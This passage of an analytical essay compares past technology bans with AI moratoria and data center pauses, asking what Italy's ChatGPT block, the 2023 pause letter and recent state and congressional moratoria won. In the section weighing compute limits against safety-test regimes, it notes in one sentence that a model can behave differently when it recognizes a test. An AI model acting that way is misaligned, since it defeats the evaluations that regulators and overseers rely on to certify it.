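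Sri Lanka defaulted on its foreign debt in the spring of 2022, and protesters drove Rajapaksa from office that July, but the ban was not the only cause. Large tax cuts in 2019, the loss of tourism during the pandemic and years of foreign borrowing had already put the country in financial trouble. The world price of urea, the main nitrogen fertilizer, also more than doubled during 2021. Even without the ban, the government might not have had enough dollars to import the usual amount.

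The rice harvests help separate the effects of the ban from those of the currency crisis. Farmers grew the main 2021–22 crop largely under the ban and harvested it before the worst fuel shortages, so the ban probably explains much of that drop of more than a third. They sowed the next crop after the ban had ended, when fertilizer was scarce and expensive and there was little diesel for tractors. That crop was still about 30 percent smaller than the same season's a year earlier, so the currency crisis could do comparable damage by itself. The annual tea figure reflects both causes. No one has produced an estimate for Sri Lanka as careful as the German one, and a precise figure for the ban's share would be guesswork.

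The ban still fits the definition of a backfire better than Germany's exit does. One of its aims was to save foreign currency, but replacement rice and compensation probably cost more than it saved. It is hard to tell from seven months whether the ban improved anyone's health.

Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban also shows that a ban is a weak threat when the people it harms know whom to blame. A government can keep a ban in place for years when its victims can be identified only through statistics, as in Germany. Sri Lanka's farmers could see what had happened to their crops and knew the government was responsible, and it gave in before the harvest. If the government had been using the ban to win a concession from fertilizer companies, the companies would only have had to wait until the next planting season.

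### American limits on stem cell funding

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines (colonies that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtained them by destroying embryos left over from fertility treatment. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

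An early version of *Growing Stem Cells*, by Furman, Murray and Stern, explains that Bush's policy made possible the first federal funding of the field. The Clinton administration had written more generous rules but had not yet funded any research under them. Bush's policy therefore expanded funding compared with the past but restricted it compared with what scientists had expected, and an estimate of the harm depends on which comparison the researcher chooses. Even so, people often describe the policy as a ban. ITIF (2012), an American technology think tank, wrote that it "banned the federal funding" of such research.

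*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used publication and citation records to compare American stem cell output with the output expected without the restriction, using a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if American scientists' output in an unaffected field doubles while their stem cell output grows from 50 papers a year to 60, the estimated shortfall is 40 percent, because the expected output is 100 papers. This estimate is valid only if the two fields would have grown at the same rate without the restriction, which nobody can observe directly.

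By this approach, American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then the field began to recover. Furman and colleagues found that the later growth came mainly from researchers at elite American institutions and Americans working with foreign partners. Leading universities could raise private money and build separate laboratories for work that the government wouldn't fund. Scientists at less wealthy institutions had fewer ways around the restriction, so the policy affected who did the research as well as how much was done.

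California's state funding, which is sometimes given credit for the recovery, can explain the later growth in American research but not the start of the recovery. In November 2004, voters approved Proposition 71, which authorized $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research over about ten years. Lawsuits delayed the bonds until 2007, and the first grants, for training scientists, went out only in 2006, when American research had already begun to recover.

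President Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research because he didn't want taxpayers' money to go to scientists who destroyed embryos. He succeeded with federal money, but the restriction helped persuade Californians to pass Proposition 71, under which the state planned to spend roughly $300 million a year on stem cells of all kinds. In the mid-2000s, the federal government was spending about $40 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. President Obama relaxed the federal rules in 2009.

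### The ban on supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the U.S. government tested whether the public would tolerate sonic booms by having military jets produce up to eight a day over Oklahoma City for about six months. At the end, roughly a quarter of residents told interviewers they couldn't learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land without special permission.

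The rule worked, in that Americans heard hardly any booms from airliners, but it limited speed when the complaint was about noise. That gives companies little reason to design quieter supersonic aircraft, which they could sell for flights across the country if the rule limited noise instead.

A speed limit had advantages over a noise limit in 1973. Officials could enforce it with radar, whereas the loudness of a boom on the ground varies with altitude, weather and the shape of the aircraft. Nobody then had a quiet design to certify. The mistake, if there was one, was leaving the rule in place for half a century without setting a date to reconsider it.

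The harm done by the rule is harder to estimate. Other factors also worked against supersonic airliners, whose absence critics sometimes blame on the rule. Harrison points out that the Senate had already ended funding for Boeing's version in 1971, after costs and technical problems had grown. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the Anglo-French Concorde in January 1973, a few months before the rule took effect. Oil prices then rose steeply, and Concorde burned a lot of fuel. Even a well-designed noise limit might not have produced a supersonic airliner in the 1970s or 1980s. Its benefit would have come later, once computers made it easier to design aircraft with weaker shock waves.

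In January 2025, Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft past the speed of sound over California and reported that no sonic boom reached the ground. At certain altitudes and modest supersonic speeds, the atmosphere bends the shock wave back upward. NASA's X-59, which first flew that October, uses a long, thin shape to spread the shock out. Its designers aim for about 75 decibels of perceived noise on the ground, compared with about 105 for Concorde. Most people would hear the X-59 as roughly an eighth as loud.

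On June 6, 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the 1973 speed limit within 180 days and to set an interim standard based on noise. The deadline passed in December 2025 with the limit still in place. Even after a president orders a repeal, the agency has to write a replacement rule and usually has to take public comments first. The FAA also needs to decide how much noise is acceptable, and NASA planned the X-59 flights partly to find out by surveying residents of the towns below.

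### Two phase-outs that worked

These four cases are included because people cite them as failures, so they can't show how often bans fail. Two phase-outs with much better results provide a useful comparison.

Oil companies added lead to petrol from the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. American regulators required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974, because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars, and then lowered the amount of lead allowed in leaded petrol. Drivers of old cars could keep buying leaded petrol for years. In the 1980s, refineries that cut lead early could sell their unused allowance to slower ones. Regulators did not ban leaded petrol completely for road vehicles until 1996. Average blood lead among Americans fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, and lower-lead petrol was a major reason. Algeria became the last country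 to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, when manufacturers could already use other propellants or pumps. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with partial cuts, and governments tightened it in 1990. The treaty gave poorer countries extra time and made exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. Harrison cites an estimate that the United States alone stood to gain about $3.5 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion.

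Harrison also notes that the chemical company DuPont came to support the protocol in part because it expected to make more money selling the substitutes. This helps explain the protocol's success, but it also limits what anyone can learn from it. Governments find it easier to ban things that companies are ready to replace, so an easy substitute may explain both why a ban passed and why it worked. Many of the substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

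| Ban | What people could use instead | Notice | What stayed legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear power | Mostly coal, gas and imports | Days for eight reactors, up to 11 years for the rest | The other reactors, until their closing dates |
| Sri Lankan fertilizer | Too little organic fertilizer | About a week | Use of stocks already in the country |
| Stem cell funding | Private, state and foreign money | None | All privately funded work |
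| Supersonic flight over land | Slower aircraft | About three years from first proposal | Supersonic flight over the sea |
| Leaded petrol | Unleaded petrol | More than 20 years to the full ban | Leaded petrol for older cars, at first |
| CFCs | Other propellants and coolants | Years, with longer for poorer countries | Essential uses |

The bans that went well came with a cleaner substitute, time to adopt it and exceptions for uses it couldn't serve. Sri Lanka's government provided too little of all three, and its ban did the most damage in the shortest time. Germany had plenty of substitute electricity, but it was more harmful than the nuclear power it replaced. The stem cell policy was narrow but came without notice, and its harm was moderate and partly temporary. Six cases are too few to show which of the three features matters most, especially since they tend to appear together. The quality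 of the substitute seems most likely, since Germany burned more coal despite eleven years' notice.

### Technologies that were never built

Lists of bans are also biased because people rarely write about technologies that nobody built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected dozens of cases in which governments or companies delayed or abandoned a technology that had looked promising. Countries gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust. Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because failures of arms control are more memorable than abandoned projects.

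Maas's list is good evidence that restraint is possible, but weaker evidence that it requires little sacrifice. As he acknowledges, governments abandoned some of these projects because they were expensive or unlikely to work, and a government loses nothing by giving up a bad project. Others ended because of political infighting. Only a few were clearly cases of giving up a valuable technology out of concern about its risks.

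Korzekwa's summary of case studies, since retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts), looks at technologies whose value is clearer. One is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa estimates that such trials might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethical rules and review boards prevented them until several vaccines had been approved by the usual route. Hardly anyone calls this a ban that backfired, because the people who might have lived can't be identified. The selection of cases therefore leaves out some restraints that did a lot of harm as well as some that did little, and it isn't obvious which it leaves out more often.

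Korzekwa also describes a harm that grows with time. Companies usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction. Builders then had fewer chances to learn, so later plants were more expensive and perhaps less safe than they might have been, which made them harder to defend. A country that lifts a ban after 40 years may therefore not end up with the industry it would have had without the ban.

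Even so, the damage can stay within one industry. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, the researcher behind those case studies, argues against writers who expect a long halt to AI to bring stagnation or tyranny. He cites American nuclear power, where no plant begun after 1978 came into service until 2023, yet the economy kept growing through other industries. The comparison is reasonable for a pause of a few decades, though AI might have mattered to more industries than nuclear power did.

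### What a halt to AI might cost

None of these bans was mainly a bargaining move. Merkel wasn't asking the utilities for anything in return for reopening reactors, and Sri Lanka's farmers had nothing to concede, so these cases can't show whether threatening an AI moratorium would win concessions. They are relevant to what the moratorium's supporters might lose if the other side refused and they had to carry out the threat.

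The German case is a reason to ask what people would use in place of whatever a moratorium stops. If it stops new data centers, companies might run older, less efficient ones harder, or build elsewhere, as bitcoin miners did when China banned mining. If it stops the training of more capable models, most users would keep using the models they have. Harrison writes that AI companies, unlike DuPont, are unlikely to support a phase-out because frontier models have no obvious substitute. That is right about the companies, but for the public an existing model is a fairly good substitute for the next one in many uses, so a pause on training would probably do much less immediate harm than a ban on using AI at all.

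The main harm from such a pause would be missed or delayed improvements, such as a drug discovered two years late. As with the lack of challenge trials, the harm could be large and almost nobody would notice it. A government might therefore find a training pause politically easy to maintain, which would make the threat more credible but also make the pause easier to continue after it had stopped being worthwhile.

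A limit on the computing power used to train a model closely resembles the supersonic rule's speed limit. Inspectors can check it fairly easily, but it stops harmless large models and permits dangerous small ones, and developers gain nothing by making a large model safer. Letting developers release any model that passes safety tests is more like a noise limit. This rewards safety work, but only if the tests can detect the danger, and a model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. Regulators today may have no reliable way to certify a very capable model, just as they had no quiet supersonic aircraft to certify in 1973. A computing limit could be the better choice for now, as long as the law also sets a date for replacing it.

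People who fear extinction can fairly object that these comparisons leave out the size of the danger. AI Impacts observes that most past technologies did harm in proportion to how much people used them, whereas one powerful AI system might endanger everyone. The break-even calculation for Germany works here too. A pause that cost $250 billion would break even if it cut the chance of a $25 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. Germany's exit failed this test because the chance of an accident was so low. People disagree far more about the chance of an AI catastrophe than about the cost of a pause, so better cost estimates would settle few arguments.

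Giving notice of a ban is also harder with AI than it was with leaded petrol. Refiners who knew that lead would be phased out invested in equipment to replace it. AI companies that expected a halt in two years might train their largest models before the deadline, or start building as many data centers as they could in the hope of an exemption. A sudden halt prevents that rush, but it gives hospitals, utilities and construction workers no time to adjust. A government could reduce the problem by freezing the largest projects immediately and phasing in the halt for everyone else. Most of the burden would then fall on the companies it wanted to bargain with.

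## What bans and proposed bans on AI have won so far

Since 2023, governments and campaigners have halted parts of the AI industry or threatened to, and a few of these cases show what they got in return. Those few are the best test of the leverage argument's fifth premise, that the party a ban hurts can grant what the ban's supporters demand.

| Episode | Demand | Who a halt hurt or would hurt | Who could grant the demand | Result so far | Evidence that the halt or threat caused it |
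|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy notices, control over personal data, age checks | OpenAI and its Italian users | OpenAI | Most of it within a month | Strong |
| Open letter, 2023 | A six-month pause in training | AI labs | AI labs or governments | No pause | Weak for the rules that came later |
| Local data center moratoria, 2025–26 | Lower bills, less noise and water use, or no data center at all | Developers | Developers, utilities and states | Company promises to pay for power | Fair for local anger, weak for moratoria |
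| Maine's vetoed bill, 2026 | A pause until November 2027 | Developers, and a town that wanted a project | The legislature and governor | Nothing | None |
| New York's permit pause, 2026 | Power supplies and payments to communities | Developers of large sites | Developers and the state | A trade group's support for the milder of two pauses | Fair |
| Texas's permit pause, 2026 | A review of effects on communities | Developers | State agencies | No known concession | None |
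| Frank Pallone's threat in Congress, 2026 | Federal rules on pollution, sites and electricity costs | Developers | Congress and the president | No new law | None |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania, 2025 | Clean power, a water limit, a community fund | Nobody, as there was no halt | The developer | A binding agreement | Not applicable |

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The regulator objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

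On April 11 the regulator offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions. Most had to be met by April 30, according to Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining what it did with personal data. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, correct or delete information about themselves and object to its use in training. It also had to change the legal basis it claimed for training and ask Italian users their age. It had later deadlines for setting up an age verification system and running a public information campaign in the Italian media.

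ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after the block began and, as Blitz Quotidiano noted, two days before the deadline. OpenAI had published the notice, given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and added a button for Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. The regulator let the service resume even though OpenAI said it could only delete false statements about people, not yet correct them.

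The evidence that the halt caused OpenAI's changes is about as strong as such evidence gets in politics. Italy's regulator published a list of conditions, and OpenAI made changes that matched it and sent the regulator a note presenting them as compliance. The other premises held too. The halt was already in force, OpenAI could meet the conditions by itself, and moving to another country wouldn't have let it serve Italian customers.

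Italy alone was probably not worth much to OpenAI at the time. The company later complained that a €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. Other European regulators, who set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the block began, were a bigger threat. So the Garante's leverage came partly from the chance that regulators in bigger markets would copy it, and a small country acting on an issue no other country cared about might have gotten less.

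The notice, form and button that OpenAI granted were also easy to provide. It was slower to meet the regulator's other demands. In November 2024 the regulator imposed the €15 million fine. The law firm ADVANT Nctm lists the lack of age verification among the reasons, along with OpenAI's failure to launch the information campaign ordered in 2023. That campaign was due after ChatGPT was back online, when the regulator had already given up its best means of pressure.

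A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which PPC Land describes as a procedural point under EU data protection law, so it never decided whether the company had broken the privacy rules. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record on generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The four-week block changed the product, while the fine took 20 months to arrive and was overturned. One likely reason is that OpenAI could keep ChatGPT running while it fought the fine, whereas a lawsuit over the block would probably have kept the service offline for longer.

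### What the block cost Italians

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected hourly records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. They measured output mainly by new software releases. Before the block, output in Italy had followed much the same pattern through the working day as output in the other countries. Italian output fell by about half on the first two business days after the block, then recovered.

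The recovery may have been quick because Italians turned to tools for getting around the block. Search and network data show that they began looking up VPNs much more and making more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers soon bypassed the block but lost working time doing so.

The drop of half was measured over only two days, and later studies give a more complicated picture. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got slower at routine tasks. They note that not everyone could evade the block, since many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, and that their results cover only the very short run. *Beyond Code* (2025)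 estimated that Italian programmers' productivity was 8.7 percent lower in the first week, and left out later weeks because evasion would have blurred the results.

All these estimates describe a small, brief harm, which made the block easier for the regulator to maintain. Evasion reduced the harm to Italian users without restoring OpenAI's legal right to operate in Italy, so it may have improved the regulator's bargaining position. It also meant that some Italians kept giving their data to a service that the regulator had blocked to protect them.

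### The open letter of March 2023

The block came eight days after a much more famous letter demanding a halt. In *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, published in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio on April 1, 2023, Lucio Scudiero wrote that the regulator had in effect granted the request for a moratorium on generative AI. But the regulator was enforcing privacy law and wanted nothing that the letter had asked for.

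The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter on March 22. It called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

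No pause followed. In May, within the six months, Google said it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he presented this as its existing plan while criticizing the letter, so it is hard to count as a concession.

In the bargaining model, the letter did not change the labs' no-deal outcome. The signatories controlled no permits, chips or budgets, and a lab that ignored them lost nothing except perhaps some goodwill. The letter is a useful counterpart to the Italian case because the labs could easily have granted its demand, but being able to concede isn't enough if refusing has no consequences.

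The letter had asked for measures including audits, new regulators and tracking of large amounts of computing power. Later that year, companies and governments took steps of roughly this kind. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers before release. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training and safety tests to the government. In November, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at a summit in Britain.

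Little government action on AI can be traced to the open letter calling for a pause. The clearest link is a letter written in April 2023 by a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. They mentioned the call for a pause, rejected some of its more alarming claims, agreed that AI needed urgent political attention, and asked for a summit of world leaders. This shows that the call had reached people who were writing law, but they had been working on the Act since 2021. The British government called the summit, and nobody has tied its reasons to either letter.

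Politicians had other reasons to act in 2023. ChatGPT had become enormously popular, GPT-4 had appeared eight days before the letter, and in May the heads of the leading labs signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The letter probably made it more respectable to discuss such risks, but that is persuasion rather than leverage, since no company is known to have offered anything to avoid the pause. Some of what followed was also short-lived, as President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

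### The campaign against data centers

Some supporters of the next demand for a halt had the power to refuse permits. Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025. In December, more than 230 organizations repeated the demand in a letter to Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the idea. He introduced his bill in March 2026.

Towns and counties moved faster than Congress. Compound Impact (2026), a newsletter that favors negotiated agreements with developers, counted 54 local moratoria in early 2026, 27 of them in Michigan. Brookings reported at least 100 by July. The two counts may not have used the same definition, so the rate of growth is uncertain, but the number clearly rose.

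Local halts depend on local power over land use, which states can take away. West Virginia did so in 2025 for data centers and the small power grids built to serve them. Hood County in Texas abandoned a proposed moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action. In such states, a developer can lobby the state government instead of making concessions. South Dakota, by contrast, passed a law protecting local control.

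Maine came close to the first statewide halt, but Brookings reports that the governor vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support. This is a small example of the fourth premise failing. One town's expected losses were enough to stop a moratorium that both chambers of the legislature had approved, without anyone making a concession. An exemption might have saved the bill with little harm to its supporters' aims.

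### New York's pause

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, became the first to impose a statewide halt on large data centers, though in May 2026 she had told reporters that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium". In June the legislature passed a moratorium that would cover data centers using at least 20 megawatts and require them to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. On July 14 Hochul ordered her own milder one-year pause on permits, which applies only from 50 megawatts. King (2026), in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, reports that the state will use the year to write rules to protect the environment and electricity customers.

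The industry's reaction is the clearest American example of insiders accepting one pause to avoid a worse one. The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supports Hochul's approach over the legislature's bill, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto that bill, so the industry still faces the threat of it while her own pause is in effect. Supporting the milder of two pauses is a small concession, though, since it requires nothing of the companies, and Tech:NYC might well have opposed Hochul's order if the legislature had passed no bill.

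Hochul has said she wants developers to bring their own power or pay extra for electricity, and also to benefit the communities where they build. Her administration suggests $1 million in local benefits per megawatt, so the smallest data center covered by the pause would owe $50 million. Developers can meet all of these demands, but the rules aren't finished, and no developer is known to have agreed to pay on those terms.

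Hochul may have trouble completing the trade even if the other side agrees. Voters supported the moratorium by two to one in an August Siena University poll, and in September, 63 percent said they wouldn't want a data center near their part of the state after it ended. Many of the voters who make the threat believable therefore don't seem to want the deal it is supposed to produce. But only 2 percent of likely voters in another poll called data centers their most important issue, so she could perhaps accept a good offer without losing much support.

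### A pause in Texas that ended after the election

In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, halted approvals for data center projects during his reelection campaign. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a scam and predicted he would lift it right after the vote. Abbott lost, and within weeks the state's environmental commission resumed issuing permits on his office's instructions. Hawking (2026) reports in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* that Abbott's office declared an investigation into the effects on communities complete, although it isn't clear what the investigation found.

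Hawking considers the pause electioneering. The timing fits that view, but a governor with two months left could have other reasons for ending a halt. Whatever the motive, developers who agreed with Hinojosa's prediction had no reason to offer Texas anything, because they could wait for the election. Those who waited were right.

Hinojosa has also promised a moratorium, to last until the legislature can pass protections, but she doesn't take office until January. That gives developers a second deadline and a strong incentive to get their permits before then, which will leave her with less to bargain over. One early approval went to a $24 billion SpaceX data center with its own gas-fired power plant.

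### The midterms

Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, counts 41 November ballot measures on data centers in ten states, and voters backed a restriction or a ban in all but one of them. Democrats also won both chambers of Congress.

The ballot measures are better evidence than the races for office. Newsweek found that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. But Republicans lost heavily across the country, and if most of those lawmakers were Republicans, many would have lost anyway.

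Even with the new majorities, a national halt isn't likely soon. President Trump has pushed for more data centers and could veto a moratorium, and an override would take two thirds of each chamber. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone would probably propose a moratorium again in the new Congress but that its support was unclear. He thought the election made binding federal rules more likely.

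### Frank Pallone's threat

Frank Pallone of New Jersey has used a moratorium as a bargaining tool more openly than any other senior legislator. He is the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the election put him in line to lead it. On June 24, he endorsed a national moratorium on data centers (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). A month later he took a more conditional position, telling Siegel that he would first seek federal "guardrails", and that if Congress couldn't achieve them, "the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real" (*Pallone plots data center crackdown*).

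His guardrails are pollution rules, standards for where data centers can go, and protection for electricity customers. He contrasted this with New York, which paused first and is writing its rules during the pause, and said either order could work. Under the bargaining model, his order is better for someone who wants only the rules, because a halt that never happens does no damage, but it depends much more on whether companies believe the threat of a halt.

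Democratic leaders did not endorse Pallone's call for a moratorium on data centers. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, said that a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Chuck Schumer, its leader in the Senate, told union officials in July that his caucus wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had not said, "Don't build data centers." Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on Pallone's own committee, understood why he had called for a moratorium but didn't support it. All these statements predate the election, and the leaders could change their minds, but Pallone can't pass a moratorium without them.

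Pallone's threat also lacks the automatic deadlines of the 1984 hazardous waste law. He has given no date, and carrying out the threat would require a new majority and the president's signature. If the guardrails fail because Republicans and the industry oppose them, the moratorium would presumably fail for the same reason.

As committee chair, Pallone could also make smaller threats that need no one's signature. He could hold hearings, demand documents, and refuse to move bills the industry wants, such as a federal law overriding state AI rules. Companies might concede more to avoid these than to avoid a national halt they don't expect. Talk of a moratorium could still help him by making the guardrails look moderate, although the experiments on radical flanks found no clear benefit from radical demands.

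He is under some pressure himself. He said he came to support a halt because about half a dozen towns in his district had recently imposed moratoria or rejected large projects. That makes his interest easy to believe, but residents of those towns will also judge any deal he accepts.

Before the July interview, Pallone's staff had spent four months meeting with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI. They asked about energy use, environmental effects and commitments to local communities. Several of those companies train frontier models and could also have answered questions about testing them, but the meetings had a different purpose.

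### Support from Josh Hawley and House Democrats

On November 11 Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on data centers. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guaranteed that rates wouldn't rise (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes the call as a reaction to Republican losses, though it fits his earlier positions. In February he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed the GRID Act, which would make data centers supply their own power.

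On December 9, Hawley introduced a bill for a one-year moratorium, according to KSHB 41's *Hawley introduces legislation to impose one-year moratorium on AI data centers* (2026). The November and December versions would pressure companies differently. No company can guarantee that rates won't rise, because rates also depend on fuel prices, storms and state regulators, so only Congress could satisfy the November condition. Under the December version, companies could wait for the moratorium to end.

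On November 17, after the election, a group of current and incoming House Democrats went further than their leaders and urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium. They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. The bill demands AI legislation, but Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine on energy costs, the electricity grid, air and water. McGovern did accuse the White House of being asleep at the switch on AI in general.

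Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican who still leads Pallone's committee, remained firmly opposed to a pause after the election (Patteson and Merino 2026, *Daily on Energy*).

### Promises to pay for electricity

Companies' main concession has been money for electricity. When a utility builds power lines or plants to serve a data center, it may spread the cost over all its customers' bills. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. The White House then arranged a wider promise, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which large technology companies and utilities agreed to keep the cost of necessary upgrades off other customers' bills. The White House held an event on the pledge on March 4, pictured in National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026).

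Sanders introduced his bill that same month, so the companies had presumably been discussing the pledge before there was any federal bill to fear. They already faced local moratoria, cancelled projects and angry customers. This opposition probably produced the pledge, because companies rarely volunteer to pay higher bills. But they might have made the same promise if residents had only complained at hearings and never asked for a moratorium. The order of events doesn't show whether the moratoria made a difference or complaints alone would have been enough.

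The order of events is more helpful with the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to write part of the pledge into law:

- On June 10 Guthrie said he wanted to turn the companies' pledge into legislation, according to Quiñones (2026), in *Guthrie doubles down on data center energy legislation*.
- On June 18 Portuondo and Siegel (2026), in *Energy and Commerce lawmakers to introduce data center bill*, described the coming bill.
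- On June 24 Pallone called for a moratorium.
- In July the committee approved the bill unanimously.
- On September 16 the House passed it, as Merino (2026), in *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*, reported. The vote was 417 to 3.
- On September 30 the Senate voted 57 to 43 to take it up, three votes short of the 60 it needed.

Pallone's call therefore can't have caused the bill, which was already under way. The call might have helped the bill win its very large majority in the House, since members who disliked a moratorium could vote for a milder measure. A simpler explanation is that an election was approaching and data centers were unpopular.

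The bill was also weak. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) explains that states would only have to consider making data centers pay for grid upgrades. They would have a year to start and two years to finish, and could then decide to do nothing. Schumer called it "toothless", and all but four Senate Democrats voted against taking it up. They wanted a law that would require data centers to pay.

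That vote makes sense as bargaining. Democrats expected to do well in November, so they had reason to think that waiting would bring a better offer, and they did win the Senate. The drawback is that the promises remain voluntary until a compulsory law passes, which still requires the president's signature. So far the campaign has won an unenforceable pledge and a bill that hasn't become law.

### Lancaster's agreement

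Lancaster, Pennsylvania, got enforceable terms from a developer in November 2025 without a moratorium. Chirisa Technology Parks wanted to build a $6 billion data center there for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. According to Compound Impact, the city council voted six to one, after several months of negotiation, to approve a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises specific things to the place where it builds.

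The developer promised to run the site entirely on clean energy under ten-year contracts, use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day, and meet noise and air standards that independent inspectors would check. It also agreed to a $20 million community fund and to requirements for dismantling the site when it closes. Any future owner has to keep the terms, and courts can enforce the environmental ones. The city offered no tax breaks.

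Compound Impact takes this as proof that towns should negotiate instead of imposing moratoria, which it says "pause the clock without changing the terms". Lancaster shows that a halt isn't always necessary, but it is weak evidence that negotiation works better, because by Compound Impact's count this was the only such agreement for an AI data center in the country. Many other towns may have tried to negotiate and gotten nothing. The developer also knew that communities elsewhere were rejecting projects, so the city may have benefited from other people's threats.

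The price was also low, with the fund in Lancaster's signed contract equal to a third of one percent of the project's cost. CoreWeave had announced an initial capacity of 100 megawatts, for which New York's suggested rate would have required $100 million in local benefits. That is five times Lancaster's fund, although the clean energy and water terms also have some value. New York's rate is still only guidance, but if developers end up paying it, that would be a good sign that a halt can raise the price.

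Compound Impact's more useful point may be that towns differ in their ability to negotiate. Lancaster had the expertise to write a long contract, but many small towns don't. The Better Data Center Project, a group of former federal workers, was getting four or five requests for help every week. For a town with no lawyer who understands electricity contracts, a moratorium may be the only way to avoid signing a bad deal, whether or not it adds leverage.

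### Whether any concession concerned the safety of AI models

The concessions so far concern electricity, water, noise and money, and none deals with how companies build or test AI models. Supporters of the leverage argument who care about frontier AI need to explain why. One explanation, which follows from the fifth premise, is that companies can pay power bills but only legislatures can enact AI law.

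Companies quickly made the promises they could make alone, but even a weak electricity bill stalled in the Senate after passing the House almost unanimously. Comprehensive AI legislation would be far more contentious. A halt also often hurts companies that have no models to make safer. Chirisa builds data centers and CoreWeave rents them out, so Lancaster could not have gotten a safety test from either by bargaining harder.

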